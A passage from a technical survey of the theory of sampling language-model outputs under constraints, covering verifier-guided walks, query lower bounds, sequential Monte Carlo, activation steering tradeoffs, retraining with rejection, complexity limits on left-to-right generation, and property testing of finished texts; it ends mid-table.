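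In the first test with a trained language model, a small transformer learned to write well-nested strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. It completed familiar openings almost perfectly but did much worse on those with many round brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it an opening of 16 round brackets and trained a verifier on 10,000 of its completions. They compared the walk with two methods that draw between 2 and 32 candidates for the next block of 1 to 16 tokens and use the verifier to choose one. The first method takes the candidate with the highest estimate, and the second samples from the candidates using the estimates. No setting of either method beat the walk on both the share of correct answers and the number of distinct correct answers, and the largest settings made about as many model calls as the walk.

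A further experiment compared output distributions on 12 unusual openings. Except early in the verifier's training, the walk came closer to the conditional distribution than left-to-right guidance did, by an approximate measure, and it needed fewer queries than rejecting whole strings.

The other experiment used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, to write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Both methods checked finished tests exactly, so every output was valid, and the experiment measured how closely the variety of outputs matched the conditional distribution. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid tests each, the error in the distribution of test lengths averaged 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for the walk and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for left-to-right guidance. The difference is a little more than twice its standard error. The share of distinct tests was almost the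 same, at 37.4% and 37.0%, and there was no clear difference in the types of object used.

These gains are modest for a method that usually takes more computation. Their size fits the theory in one respect, because errors build up slowly and both tasks involve short texts. On the three-letter task with trained verifiers, where Rohatgi and colleagues could vary the length, the walk's advantage grew as the texts got longer.

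### Rough estimates cost about a factor of $n$

With exact values, on the order of $n$ queries are enough, and they are necessary because the target might be a single unknown string of $n$ bits. The walk needs about $n^2$. Hayes and Sinclair asked in 2010 whether another method could close this gap. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved in June 2026, in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. Their result covers methods that can query, for any prefix, an estimate of its probability under the target that is correct to within a constant factor, and exactly correct for finished texts. Such a method can't guarantee a total variation distance of 1/10 or less if it makes far fewer than $n^2/\log^2 n$ queries.

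The proof hides which value of the first bit is more likely under the target, where that value has probability 0.65, say. A sampler that does not identify this value will be too far from at least one of the two possible targets. The estimates for the first bit are the same for both values, which is allowed because the true probabilities differ by less than a factor of two. The only evidence comes later in the text, and the construction ensures that each part of the text provides very little of it.

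The rest of the text consists of about $n/\log n$ blocks. Each block offers many branches, and each branch multiplies the probability of the text by either a high or a low weight. If the text starts with the favoured bit, half of the branches have the high weight. If it starts with the other bit, a small share of those branches, of order $(\log n)/n$, have the low weight instead. A complete text passes through so many blocks that it almost certainly meets one of the changed branches, and this makes texts with the unfavoured first bit less likely overall. (Once a text has met one, the later blocks go back to normal, so the effect never exceeds a constant factor.)

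A single query reveals very little about this, because about half of the branches have a low weight anyway. The method has to detect a slight difference in frequency, such as 49.5% instead of 50%, which takes tens of thousands of observations. In general, detecting a difference of size $d$ takes about $1/d^2$ observations. Here $d$ is of order $(\log n)/n$, so the method needs on the order of $n^2/\log^2 n$ observations.

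The estimate for a long prefix is a product of all the weights along it, so one query could reveal information about many blocks. To prevent this, the construction gives each branch a secret key of about $2\log n$ bits and assigns probability zero to any text that continues with a different key. A query that skips ahead almost always returns zero and reveals nothing, so a method has to find each key bit by bit, working forwards from the start.

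Like the secret-string bound of Botta and colleagues, this result is an unconditional bound on the number of queries. It also applies to a family of targets designed to be difficult. The logarithms matter too for texts of ordinary length. At $n = 1{,}000$, $\log^2 n$ is about 100 in base 2, and the constants are unknown. The bound therefore doesn't show how many queries a particular text of 1,000 tokens needs.

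### When the target is one of a known set

The hard targets work because there are so many of them. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi show that a method can do better if it knows a limited list $\mathcal F$ of possible targets, including all of their probabilities. A simple version of their method goes like this:

1. Average all the distributions still on the list.
2. Write a text token by token from this average, and query the estimates along the way.
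3. If the estimate for some prefix is much higher than the average (at least $2R$ times as high, where the estimates are correct to within a factor of $R$), stop and cross off every distribution that gives the prefix too little probability to fit the estimate. Return to step 1.
4. If this almost never happens any more, the average is close enough to the target for ordinary rejection sampling to finish the job.

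Step 3 removes at least half of the list each time. A distribution that fits the estimate must give the prefix at least twice the average probability across the list, and at most half of the distributions on any list can do that. So a list of a million targets allows at most 20 rounds of removal.

After each round, the full method continues from where it got stuck instead of starting a new text. It needs on the order of $n\sqrt{\log|\mathcal F|}$ queries, multiplied by the number of possible tokens and some smaller factors. This beats the quadratic bound whenever $\log|\mathcal F|$ is well below $n^2$. Even with a list of $e^n$ possible targets, the method needs about $n^{1.5}$ queries. The lower bound is known to hold for lists of size around $e^{n^4}$, but what happens for sizes roughly between $e^{n^2}$ and $e^{n^4}$ is an open question.

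Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi present this as a simplified model of test-time training, in which a system updates a model's weights while it works on a single problem, as the mathematics system AlphaProof did. The analogy is limited because their method saves queries but not computing time. It has to go through the whole list, which is infeasible when the list contains $e^{1000}$ distributions.

### Many drafts at once

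The walk makes its moves one after another, so extra processors don't help much. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lipkin and colleagues used to correct token blocking, can apply the same estimates to many drafts in parallel. With $N$ particles, it works as follows:

1. Start with $N$ empty texts.
2. Add one token from the base model to each text.
3. Give each text a weight equal to its new estimate divided by its estimate before the last token.
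4. Draw $N$ texts from the current ones, with repeats allowed, in proportion to their weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the texts are finished, and output one of the last $N$ at random.

Earlier results mostly described what happens as $N$ grows without limit. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved a bound for a finite number of particles. The total variation distance from the target is at most

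$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2\, A\,(\chi^2+1)}{N}}.$$

Here $A$ is the largest factor by which any single token can raise the true chance of success. The term $\chi^2$ measures the error of the estimates by bounding, at each length, the chi-square divergence of the correct distribution over prefixes from the one the estimates imply. This divergence is an average over prefixes, so a few bad estimates need not invalidate the guarantee. The conclusion is also stronger than the one for the walk under average errors.

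For 100 tokens, $A = 2$ and perfect estimates, however, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires two million particles. With the 32 particles that Golowich, Chen and colleagues used in their mathematics experiments, the bound is about 25, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

Sequential Monte Carlo also needs many particles, however good its estimates are. With a single particle, step 4 can only choose that one draft, so the output is an ordinary sample from the base model. Even with perfect estimates, the method needs at least on the order of $\sqrt n$ particles to achieve any useful accuracy, while the exact rule needs only one draft. Golowich, Chen and colleagues fix this by adding rejection. Their version picks a surviving draft at random, adds a token, and keeps the result with a probability proportional to the ratio of the new estimate to the old one,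 repeating until it has $N$ survivors. With perfect estimates, this version needs only one particle.

When the estimates are correct only to within a constant factor, no fixed number of particles is enough. Golowich, Chen and colleagues prove that every method of this type that doesn't look ahead needs at least on the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ particles. Their own guarantee requires far more, and they leave the gap open.

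The test of the theory used a task in which the right answer could be calculated. The base model was a language model with one prompt, and the target was the same model with a different prompt. Both quantities in the bound predicted the error well. Sampling was less accurate when the probabilities of single tokens had to change a lot, and when the estimates were worse.

The theory was less successful on mathematics problems. On most problems in the Math500 collection, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles was more reliable than the simpler method of drawing 32 complete answers and keeping the one with the best score. But a verifier with more accurate estimates did not produce more correct answers, and the less accurate one often did better. The paper suggests that a theory of sampling may not be the right way to explain accuracy on such benchmarks. This is plausible, because someone who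 wants one correct answer is not aiming for fidelity to a target distribution.

### Errors at each step and errors in total

The results so far suggest that rough estimates are good enough for an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove a lower bound that seems to contradict this. They measure the quality of a verifier by its Bellman error, which is the inconsistency described above: how far the estimate for a prefix is from the average of the estimates one token later. If these two numbers can differ by a factor of up to $1+\varepsilon$, then any method that guarantees a total variation distance of at most 1/3 needs time of order

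$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$$

in the worst case, where $T$ is the number of steps. That is exponential in the length of the text.

In the construction with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $T = 60$, the model flips 60 fair coins. The verifier's score is 1 for every prefix of up to 40 bits. If the first 40 bits match a secret string, the score then doubles with each further bit and ends at $2^{20}$. Otherwise, it halves with each bit and ends at $2^{-20}$. The score never changes by more than a factor of two in one step, so the Bellman error is within the limit.

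The target weights each text's probability under the model by its final score. Texts that begin with the secret string together have a probability of $2^{-40}$ and each have a score of $2^{20}$, so their product is $2^{-20}$. All other texts together have a probability of nearly 1 and each have a score of $2^{-20}$, so their product is almost the same. The target therefore puts slightly more than half of its probability on texts that begin with the secret string, and an accurate sampler has to produce one at least one time in six. The scores give no information about the secret string until the 41st bit, so the sampler has to try at least 183 billion beginnings one by one.

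The bound assumes that the method can learn about the base model only by drawing tokens from it, and that it has examined every prefix of the text it returns. The proof also uses an alphabet of $1+\varepsilon$ tokens, which only makes sense when $\varepsilon$ is a whole number. This looks easy to fix for a smaller $\varepsilon$ by letting the model make a real choice only once every $k$ steps, where $(1+\varepsilon)^k$ is about 2, and writing a fixed token at the other steps. With 1,000 steps, the formula gives about 2 for a Bellman error of 0.1%, 760 for 1%, and $10^{14}$ for 5%.

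The two results don't contradict each other, because each uses $\varepsilon$ for a different error. The walk's guarantee limits the total error at every prefix, measured as the ratio of the estimate to the true value, whereas Zhu and Lu limit the error each step may add. If all the steps err in the same direction, their errors multiply, and the total can reach $(1+\varepsilon)^T$ after $T$ steps. In the 60-bit example, the verifier's score is still 1 after the secret string, although the true expected score is $2^{20}$. The estimate is too low by a factor of about a million, so the example is far outside the conditions under which the walk is fast.

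Conversely, if every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, the error at one step can't exceed a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. A verifier's estimates can therefore all be off by a factor of two, with errors that vary considerably from one token to the next, without requiring exponential computation, as long as the errors do not accumulate.

Zhu and Lu also prove upper bounds for both cases. If the Bellman error is at most of order $1/T$, the errors accumulate to at most a constant factor, and sequential Monte Carlo needs a number of particles proportional to $T$, or about $T^2$ steps of work, which nearly matches the quadratic lower bound. The same bounds hold if the total error at every prefix is at most a constant factor. Left-to-right guidance with a single draft has a distance of at most $2T\varepsilon$ from the target, so its guarantee is only useful when $\varepsilon$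 is below $1/(2T)$. These upper bounds require that consecutive estimates never differ by more than a fixed factor. This rules out estimates of zero, so the bounds strictly cover only soft targets, not hard constraints.

The distinction affects how to train a verifier. Some training methods reduce the Bellman error by comparing each estimate with the estimates one token later, but for long texts this error has to be very small. Rohatgi and colleagues instead fit the estimates directly to final results, which aims to reduce the total error, and that error only has to be within a constant factor. Neither method guarantees accuracy at every prefix. A text of 60 bits has more than $10^{18}$ possible prefixes, and 10,000 training completions cover almost none of them.

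## Steering activations and retraining the model

Guidance with a value function leaves the base model unchanged and corrects each of its choices, which takes extra queries. Generation would take less computation if the model itself were changed so that ordinary left-to-right sampling produced valid texts. Activation steering shifts the model's internal state while it runs, and retraining changes its weights.

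### Finding and adding a direction

A transformer represents the text so far as lists of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. The last layer's activations determine a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Many researchers think that a concept such as politeness corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a common way to find such a direction and use it:

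1. Collect prompts that express the concept and others that don't.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average over the second group from the average over the first. The difference is the steering vector $v$.
4. During generation, replace the activations $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Once the vector is known, steering adds almost nothing to the cost of each token.

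Taimeskhanov and colleagues work with a simplified, perfectly trained model in which the logits are a linear function of the activations. In that model, steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales. Here $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after the first group of prompts minus its average after the second. Suppose a request can begin with "Send", "Please" or "Kindly", with $M$ equal to 0, 1 and 2:

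| Strength $\alpha$ | "Send" | "Please" | "Kindly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

As steering gets stronger, "Please" becomes more likely and then less likely. A token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the current average, and that average keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token has a single peak, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely, so very strong steering makes the model start every request with "Kindly". The peak also depends on the context, so no single strength suits every prompt.

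The exact value-function rule would give the ideal shift in the logits by adding to each token's logit the logarithm of the chance of success after that token. This shift depends on the whole prefix and is minus infinity for a token that leads to a dead end. In the simplified model, a steering vector instead shifts a token's logit by the same finite amount after every prefix.

### A floor under every token

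Suppose that all logits stay between $-B$ and $B$, and let $V$ now stand for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax divides $e^{\text{logit}}$ for one token by the sum of these terms over all tokens. The numerator is at least $e^{-B}$ and the sum is at most $V e^{B}$, so every token has probability at least

$$\frac{e^{-B}}{V e^{B}} = \frac{e^{-2B}}{V}.$$

Most transformers rescale the last activations to a standard size before computing the logits, so $B$ does not grow with the steering strength. Therefore, if the constraint bans even one token, a steered model without blocking has a violation rate above zero.

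Even a small chance of writing a banned token at each step makes a violation likely in a long enough text. If the model writes a banned token with probability at least $\varepsilon$ at every step, a text of $n$ tokens breaks the constraint with probability at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 tokens, a per-token probability of one in 1,000 gives a 63% probability of violation, one in 10,000 gives 9.5%, and one in a million gives 0.1%.

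The floor can be extremely low. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $B = 10$, it is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ per token, or one violation in roughly 50 billion texts of 1,000 tokens. With $B = 5$, it is one violation in about 2 million such texts. The floor therefore rules out strict validity but still allows a guarantee that permits a small violation rate.

This limit comes from the method rather than the task, since token blocking keeps the banned token out entirely without extra model calls. Many programs already drop the least likely tokens before each draw, which also removes the floor, but they don't check whether those tokens are invalid.

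### What stronger steering costs

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves one bound on the benefit of steering and another on the damage it does. Both bounds are simplest for one-token answers.

To bound the benefit of steering, Wolf and colleagues assume that it moves the final activations in a direction that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones by a margin $\Delta$. At strength $r$, the odds of an unacceptable answer are then at most $e^{-2\Delta\lambda r}$ times the odds without steering, where $\lambda$ is a constant of the model. They state this as a lower bound on the share of acceptable answers minus the share of unacceptable ones, and the bound at first grows roughly in proportion to $r$.

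For the damage, they assume that steering acts like random noise on the leading answers to unrelated questions. If the model used to answer such a question correctly with probability $P_0$, the new probability is at most

$$\frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,a\,(1 + b r^2)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the question. This bound is itself probabilistic. With ten leading answers, the theorem guarantees it with probability 80%.

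In the example below, 75% of answers are unacceptable without steering and $P_0$ is 0.8. The constants $\Delta\lambda = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ are illustrative, though Wolf and colleagues estimated values of $\Delta\lambda$ between 0.1 and 3.

| Strength $r$ | Unacceptable answers, at most | Correct answers to other questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 80% |
| 1 | 29% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 42% |
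| 7.5 | about one in a million | 12% |

A little steering is worthwhile because the damage is at first proportional to $r^2$, but pushing the violation rate close to zero does a lot of damage. The first bound also assumes much of what a user would want to know, namely that the vector separates good answers from bad ones for the question at hand, including questions that an attacker has designed. Nobody can check this for every prompt.

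Neither theory gives a lower bound on the number of queries. Only the general limits carry over to steering. A steered model still writes from left to right with limited computation per token, so it cannot sample accurately from a conditional distribution that is hard for every program that works this way.

### How reliably steering works

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured the trade-off for seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj offered the model two answers to each question and recorded the probability of the one that showed the behaviour. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the most effective steering strength in either direction that limited the drop in scores on three standard benchmarks to at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that setting on new questions.

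The steering settings changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. With the 1-point budget, no steering was the best permitted choice in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed both the behaviour test and the benchmark test on new questions. With the 3-point budget, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests, and with the 5-point budget, 43 of 56 did. Raj cautions that the result for the 1-point budget may partly reflect statistical uncertainty.

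The protected benchmarks also missed some damage. Settings chosen under the 3-point budget lowered scores by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among those benchmarks. That test used only 64 problems, and just 14 of the 56 drops were statistically clear. In free-form writing, steering away from flattery lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering toward it raised the score to 2.77. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered.

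How well a steering vector works depends heavily on the examples used to build it. In one set of tests in *Genesis Steering* (2026), a vector built from randomly drawn training data succeeded in 16% of outputs at strength 4, 80% at strength 6 and 98% at strength 8. A vector built from 128 examples that ranked highest on a particular score succeeded in only 52% at strength 8, and 48% of its outputs were degenerate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering vectors are brittle when prompts change.

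Even the best of these results leaves a failure rate of 2%, which is hundreds of millions of times the softmax floor for $B = 10$. In practice, how well one direction captures the behaviour limits steering long before the softmax floor does.

### Filtered models with no efficient equivalent

Retraining can change a model much more than one steering vector can, but Kim and colleagues note that it is subject to the same computational lower bound. They also prove that, if P ≠ NP, some conditional distributions have no efficient left-to-right equivalent.

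The base model generates a logical formula, a separator and a value for each variable, and a text is valid if the values make the formula true. For example, the formula "($v_1$ or not $v_2$ or $v_3$) and (not $v_1$ or not $v_3$)" gives a valid text when followed by the values 110, but not when followed by 010. It is easy to check whether a finished text is valid. Under the distribution conditioned on validity, a formula has a positive probability of appearing exactly when it has a solution.

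Suppose a retrained model has this distribution and computes each next-token probability in polynomial time. We could then check whether a formula has a solution by feeding the formula to the model one token at a time and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The product would be zero exactly when there is no solution. This would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. Unlike in Pachet and Roy's construction, one fixed model and one fixed constraint cover every formula, because the formula is part of the text.

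For a model that uses plain softmax, the theorem holds without assuming P ≠ NP, because the model gives every formula a positive probability. The assumption is needed only for models that can assign zero probability, for example by blocking tokens. The theorem rules out only an exact match to the conditional distribution. If the hard formulas make up 1% of that distribution, a model that never writes them but is otherwise perfect is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of it.

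### Training first and rejecting afterwards

Because a good approximation may still exist, Kim and colleagues combine retraining with rejection sampling in a method called GUARD. They train a model $\pi'$ to imitate the conditional distribution, then draw texts from $\pi'$ until one passes the checker. With an exact checker, the violation rate is zero however poor the training was. If $p'$ is the share of texts from $\pi'$ that are valid and $q$ is the distribution of the accepted texts, then

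$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid C) \,\|\, \pi') = \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid C) \,\|\, q) + \ln\frac{1}{p'}.$$

The first term on the right measures how much the output is distorted, and the second measures how much computation rejection takes. Neither can be negative, so training that makes the left side small keeps both small.

Training samples texts from the current $\pi'$, weights each valid one in proportion to $\pi(x)/\pi'(x)$, and makes the heavily weighted texts more likely. At first almost none of the sampled texts are valid, so there is little to learn from. Before the main training, Kim and colleagues therefore use a prompt such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" and fine-tune the model on the valid results.

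| Task | Valid before training | Valid after training | Average draws before | Average draws after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" within 30 tokens | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 | 2.4 |
| Happy ending after a gloomy opening | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 | 3.3 |

Training for the first task used 800,000 sampled texts. Each output then takes about 433 fewer draws, so after about 1,850 outputs the draws saved equal the number used in training. This count leaves out the computation needed to update the weights.

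The accepted texts still differ from the conditional distribution by a KL divergence of 0.633 nats, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.56, so the paper's description of "almost preserving" the ideal distribution is generous. But simpler methods did much worse. Kim and colleagues also tried letting the model write freely and forcing "amazing" as the last token if it hadn't appeared. This is close to token blocking with a length limit, and its divergence was 6.06 nats, almost the maximum for blocking, $\ln 435$. Prompting alone often produced valid texts, but they tended to be generic and to use the word near the beginning.

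The bound of $1/p$ draws does not apply to GUARD, because GUARD does not draw its outputs from the base model. It does part of the computation during training instead. If valid texts are so rare that neither the base model nor a prompted version ever produces one, the training has no valid examples to start from.

### Limits at any training cost

More training would not always help. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) allows unlimited data and computing time for finding a model's weights. It requires only that the trained model run in polynomial time and be compact, meaning that the number of weights grows at most polynomially with the length of the text.

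Their results assume that NP is not contained in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve given a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The weights of a compact model are such a hint. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists widely believe it.

The texts are again formulas followed by solutions. To test whether a formula is solvable, Lin and colleagues build a second formula that always has a solution, but has a solution starting with 1 only if the original is solvable. One way is to add a new first variable and require the original formula to hold only when that variable is 1. The model's probability of writing a 1 right after the new formula then shows whether the original is solvable. If a compact model computed all such probabilities correctly, its weights would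 serve as a hint for every formula of a given length.

Lin and colleagues prove a stronger result that deals with the softmax objection. For some distributions, no compact model can compute every next-token probability to within a constant factor, even if it uses random numbers, and even when every text has positive probability. A model that isn't compact can avoid this limit by storing every answer in a table, but a table for texts of 100 bits needs around $10^{30}$ entries.

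This remains a worst-case result. A compact model has to fail after some prefixes, but they could be prefixes that hardly ever occur.

### When the order of writing is the obstacle

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for typical texts. The proof uses a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but which no polynomial-size circuit can invert on more than a negligible share of random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

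Suppose the base model outputs $2n$ fair coin flips, and a text is valid if its first half equals a function $f$ of its second half. A sample from the conditional distribution is then $f(x)$ followed by $x$, for a random $x$. Rejection sampling needs $2^n$ draws on average to produce one, but an ordinary program can choose $x$ at random, compute $f(x)$, and print $f(x)$ followed by $x$.

A left-to-right model without hidden memory has to commit to $f(x)$ before it writes $x$. With small primes, for example, it would have to write 8051 and then find its factors, 83 and 97. If a model could do this well, we could use it to invert $f$ by giving it $f(x)$ as a prefix and letting it continue. Arnon and colleagues show that if the KL divergence of the target from the model's distribution is $d$ bits, the continuation is a correct answer with probability at least $2^{-d}$. Any efficient method succeeds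 with probability below $1/n$ for large $n$, so the divergence must exceed $\log_2 n$ bits. By a similar argument, a model within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target would invert $f$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$, so the distance can't be much below 1/2.

The result limits fidelity but not validity, because a model can always produce valid text by printing one memorised pair. It also depends on the order in which the model writes tokens. A model that can insert tokens anywhere can write $x$ first and then put $f(x)$ in front of it, and Arnon and colleagues prove that this samples the distribution exactly and efficiently. Writing from right to left would also work.

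Some distributions are hard to generate in any fixed order. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. In any order, the bits already written give a model no usable information about the next one, so it can't closely reproduce the distribution without the seed. Free insertion helps with some generators but not with every distribution that an ordinary program can sample. Arnon and colleagues construct a distribution for which it doesn't help, using one-way functions that are especially hard to invert.

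### Hidden state and scratch work

A left-to-right program can easily output $f(x)$ and then $x$ if it can choose $x$ privately and remember it. Arnon and colleagues bound the memory this takes by proving that a program without hidden memory can closely imitate one with $k$ bits of it, using about $2^k$ times as much computation, up to polynomial factors. Ten hidden bits therefore reduce the computation by a factor of roughly 1,000 at most, and hidden memory proportional to $\log n$ does not remove the obstacle. The activations that a transformer stores between tokens don't count as hidden memory, because the model could recompute them from the visible text.

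Scratch text can make a model more powerful even if the system deletes it before showing the output. The model can write $x$ in the scratch text, then $f(x)$ and $x$ in the visible part. Lin and colleagues show that scratch text adds power only if it comes before the output. For example, a model could write values for some variables, then a formula that those values satisfy, and the system could delete the values. With suitable choices, the visible texts are exactly the formulas that have a solution, which no compact model can achieve without scratch text.

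However, scratch text makes the probability of the visible text hard to compute, because that probability is a sum over all the scratch texts that could have led to it. Methods that correct token blocking by comparing the probabilities of finished texts therefore don't work on the visible text alone.

Scratch work removes the obstacle only when the model can choose the problem and its solution together. If the user's prompt already contains $f(x)$, the model still has to invert the function, and under the same assumption no polynomial amount of scratch text is enough. For example, being able to choose prime factors first and then multiply them does not help a model factor a particular 600-digit number supplied by the user.

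## Checking a finished text, exactly or approximately

Steering and retraining alone leave some chance of an invalid output, so a system that must never release one usually ends with an outcome checker. Most of the methods so far assumed that this checker is exact and fast. That is reasonable for syntax and length, but nobody has an exact checker for politeness or factual accuracy. When valid texts are rare, a checker that is wrong 1% of the time can accept more invalid texts than valid ones.

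### Reading only part of a text

An exact checker has to read the whole text even for a rule as simple as "the forbidden token must not appear". If it accepts a clean text without looking at position 417, it will also accept the same text with the forbidden token there. Reading positions at random doesn't help much. If one forbidden token sits at a random place among $n$ tokens, a checker that reads $q$ of them finds it with probability $q/n$. To catch it two times in three without ever rejecting a clean text, the checker has to read two-thirds of the text.

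Property testing is an easier task. A tester must accept valid texts with probability at least 2/3. It must reject, with the same probability, any text that is $\varepsilon$-far from valid, meaning it differs from every valid text of the same length in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its positions. It may give either answer for texts in between. Under the forbidden-token rule, a far text has forbidden tokens in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its positions, so $q$ random reads miss them all with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, 110 reads are enough for a text of any length.

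Alon, Krivelevich and colleagues proved in *Regular Languages are Testable with a Constant Number of Queries* that every regular constraint has a tester of this kind. The number of positions it reads depends on $\varepsilon$ and the automaton but not on the length of the text. A text that is far from valid must contain many short stretches that no valid text could have in the same place, because otherwise a few changes where acceptable stretches meet would repair it. The tester reads random stretches of various lengths and rejects the text if it finds an impossible one. However, the central step of the proof requires very long texts. For an automaton with 100 states, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and the largest constant that their lemma allows, the text must be longer than about 4.5 billion symbols.

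A tester can check some regular constraints without reading any of the text. If the number of ones must be even, changing one bit makes any invalid string valid, so no long string is far from valid and a tester may accept everything. Bathie and Fijalkow (2025), in *The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing*, prove that the number of positions a tester must read for a regular constraint is either zero, of order $1/\varepsilon$, or of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. Their classification covers testers that always accept valid texts and choose all their positions in advance. The extra logarithm arises for rules such as "between each c and the next d, the number of b's must be even". A faulty segment can have any length, so the tester has to try windows of many sizes. In this example, a tester that can choose positions based on what it has already read avoids the extra logarithm by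 reading outwards until it finds the c and the d.

### Brackets and formulas

Outside the regular constraints, the number of reads can grow with the length $n$ of the text, even when $\varepsilon$ stays fixed.

| Constraint | Positions a tester must read |
|---|---|
| Even number of ones | None, for long texts |
| No forbidden token | Of order $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Well-nested brackets of one type | At most of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ |
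| Well-nested brackets of two or more types | Between about $n^{1/5}$ and $n^{2/5}$ |
| Formulas with two variables per clause | At most of order $\sqrt n$ |
| Some formulas with three variables per clause | Proportional to $n$ |

With one type of bracket, a tester can estimate from a sample how many brackets open and close in each part of the text. With two types, it must also check that matching brackets have the same type, and it can't easily tell which brackets match. In *Improved bounds for testing Dyck languages*, Fischer, Magniez and Starikovskaya derive their lower bound from the problem of checking whether two strings of zeros, ones and blanks are identical once the blanks are removed, as "0 _ 1" and "_ 0 1" are. They turn each pair of strings into one bracket text, in which the blanks become pairs like `()` and the zeros and ones become brackets of different types that must match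 across the middle. To compare the 500th non-blank symbol of each string, a tester has to know how many blanks come before it, and a sample gives only a rough count. For a million brackets, the lower and upper bounds are about 16 and 250 reads, if we ignore constants and logarithms, compared with about 4 and 10,000 previously.

A tester for balanced brackets that must never reject a valid text has to read a constant share of it, even with only one type of bracket. An example is a text whose first three-quarters are opening brackets and whose last quarter are closing brackets. At least a quarter of its brackets must change to balance it. But after reading any quarter of the text, a tester has no proof of an error, because the unread part could still balance what it has read. In *Languages that are Recognized by Simple Counter Automata are not necessarily Testable*, Lachish and Newman found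 another language that a simple machine with a counter can recognise, but for which the number of reads must grow with some power of $\log n$.

The strongest bound applies when the text must satisfy a fixed logical formula by assigning true or false to each of its $n$ variables. Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, prove that for some formulas with three variables per clause, a tester must read a constant fraction of the text. This is surprising because the three values in a violated clause are always enough to prove that a text is invalid.

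Ben-Sasson and colleagues use formulas that require certain small groups of bits to each contain an even number of ones. The hard texts violate just one of these requirements, chosen at random, but they are far from valid because repairing one group upsets others. Checking the groups one by one would take a lot of reading, since there are about as many groups as bits. A tester could also combine requirements. If bits 1, 2 and 3 must have an even sum, and so must bits 3, 4 and 5, then bit 3 drops out and bits 1, 2, 4 and 5 must have an even sum. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that very few bits drop out when a tester combines many requirements, so combining them doesn't save much reading.

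### Why these bounds seldom matter

For these guarantees, a checker can usually read the whole text. At the speeds Asadulaev measured, a small language model takes about ten seconds to write 1,000 tokens, and an automaton can read them in well under a millisecond. A checker can also test a text exactly against the hard formulas of Ben-Sasson and colleagues, in time proportional to the number of variables and the size of the formula.

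A tester's approximate answer is also of little use when a single token can break the constraint. One missing bracket makes a JSON file unreadable, and a ten-digit phone number takes up only 1% of a 1,000-character text. Property testing is more useful for data too large to read in full, where a rough answer is enough. Guarantees about generated text more often fail because the checker misjudges a text it has read in full.

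### When the checker makes mistakes

Let $\tau$ be the probability that a checker accepts a valid text, and $f$ the probability that it accepts an invalid one. A draw from the base model is valid and passes with probability $p\tau$. It is invalid and passes with probability $(1-p)f$. The violation rate among accepted texts is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p\tau + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose the checker never rejects a valid text, so $\tau = 1$. The table gives the violation rate for two values of $f$.

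| Satisfaction probability $p$ | $f = 1\%$ | $f = 0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
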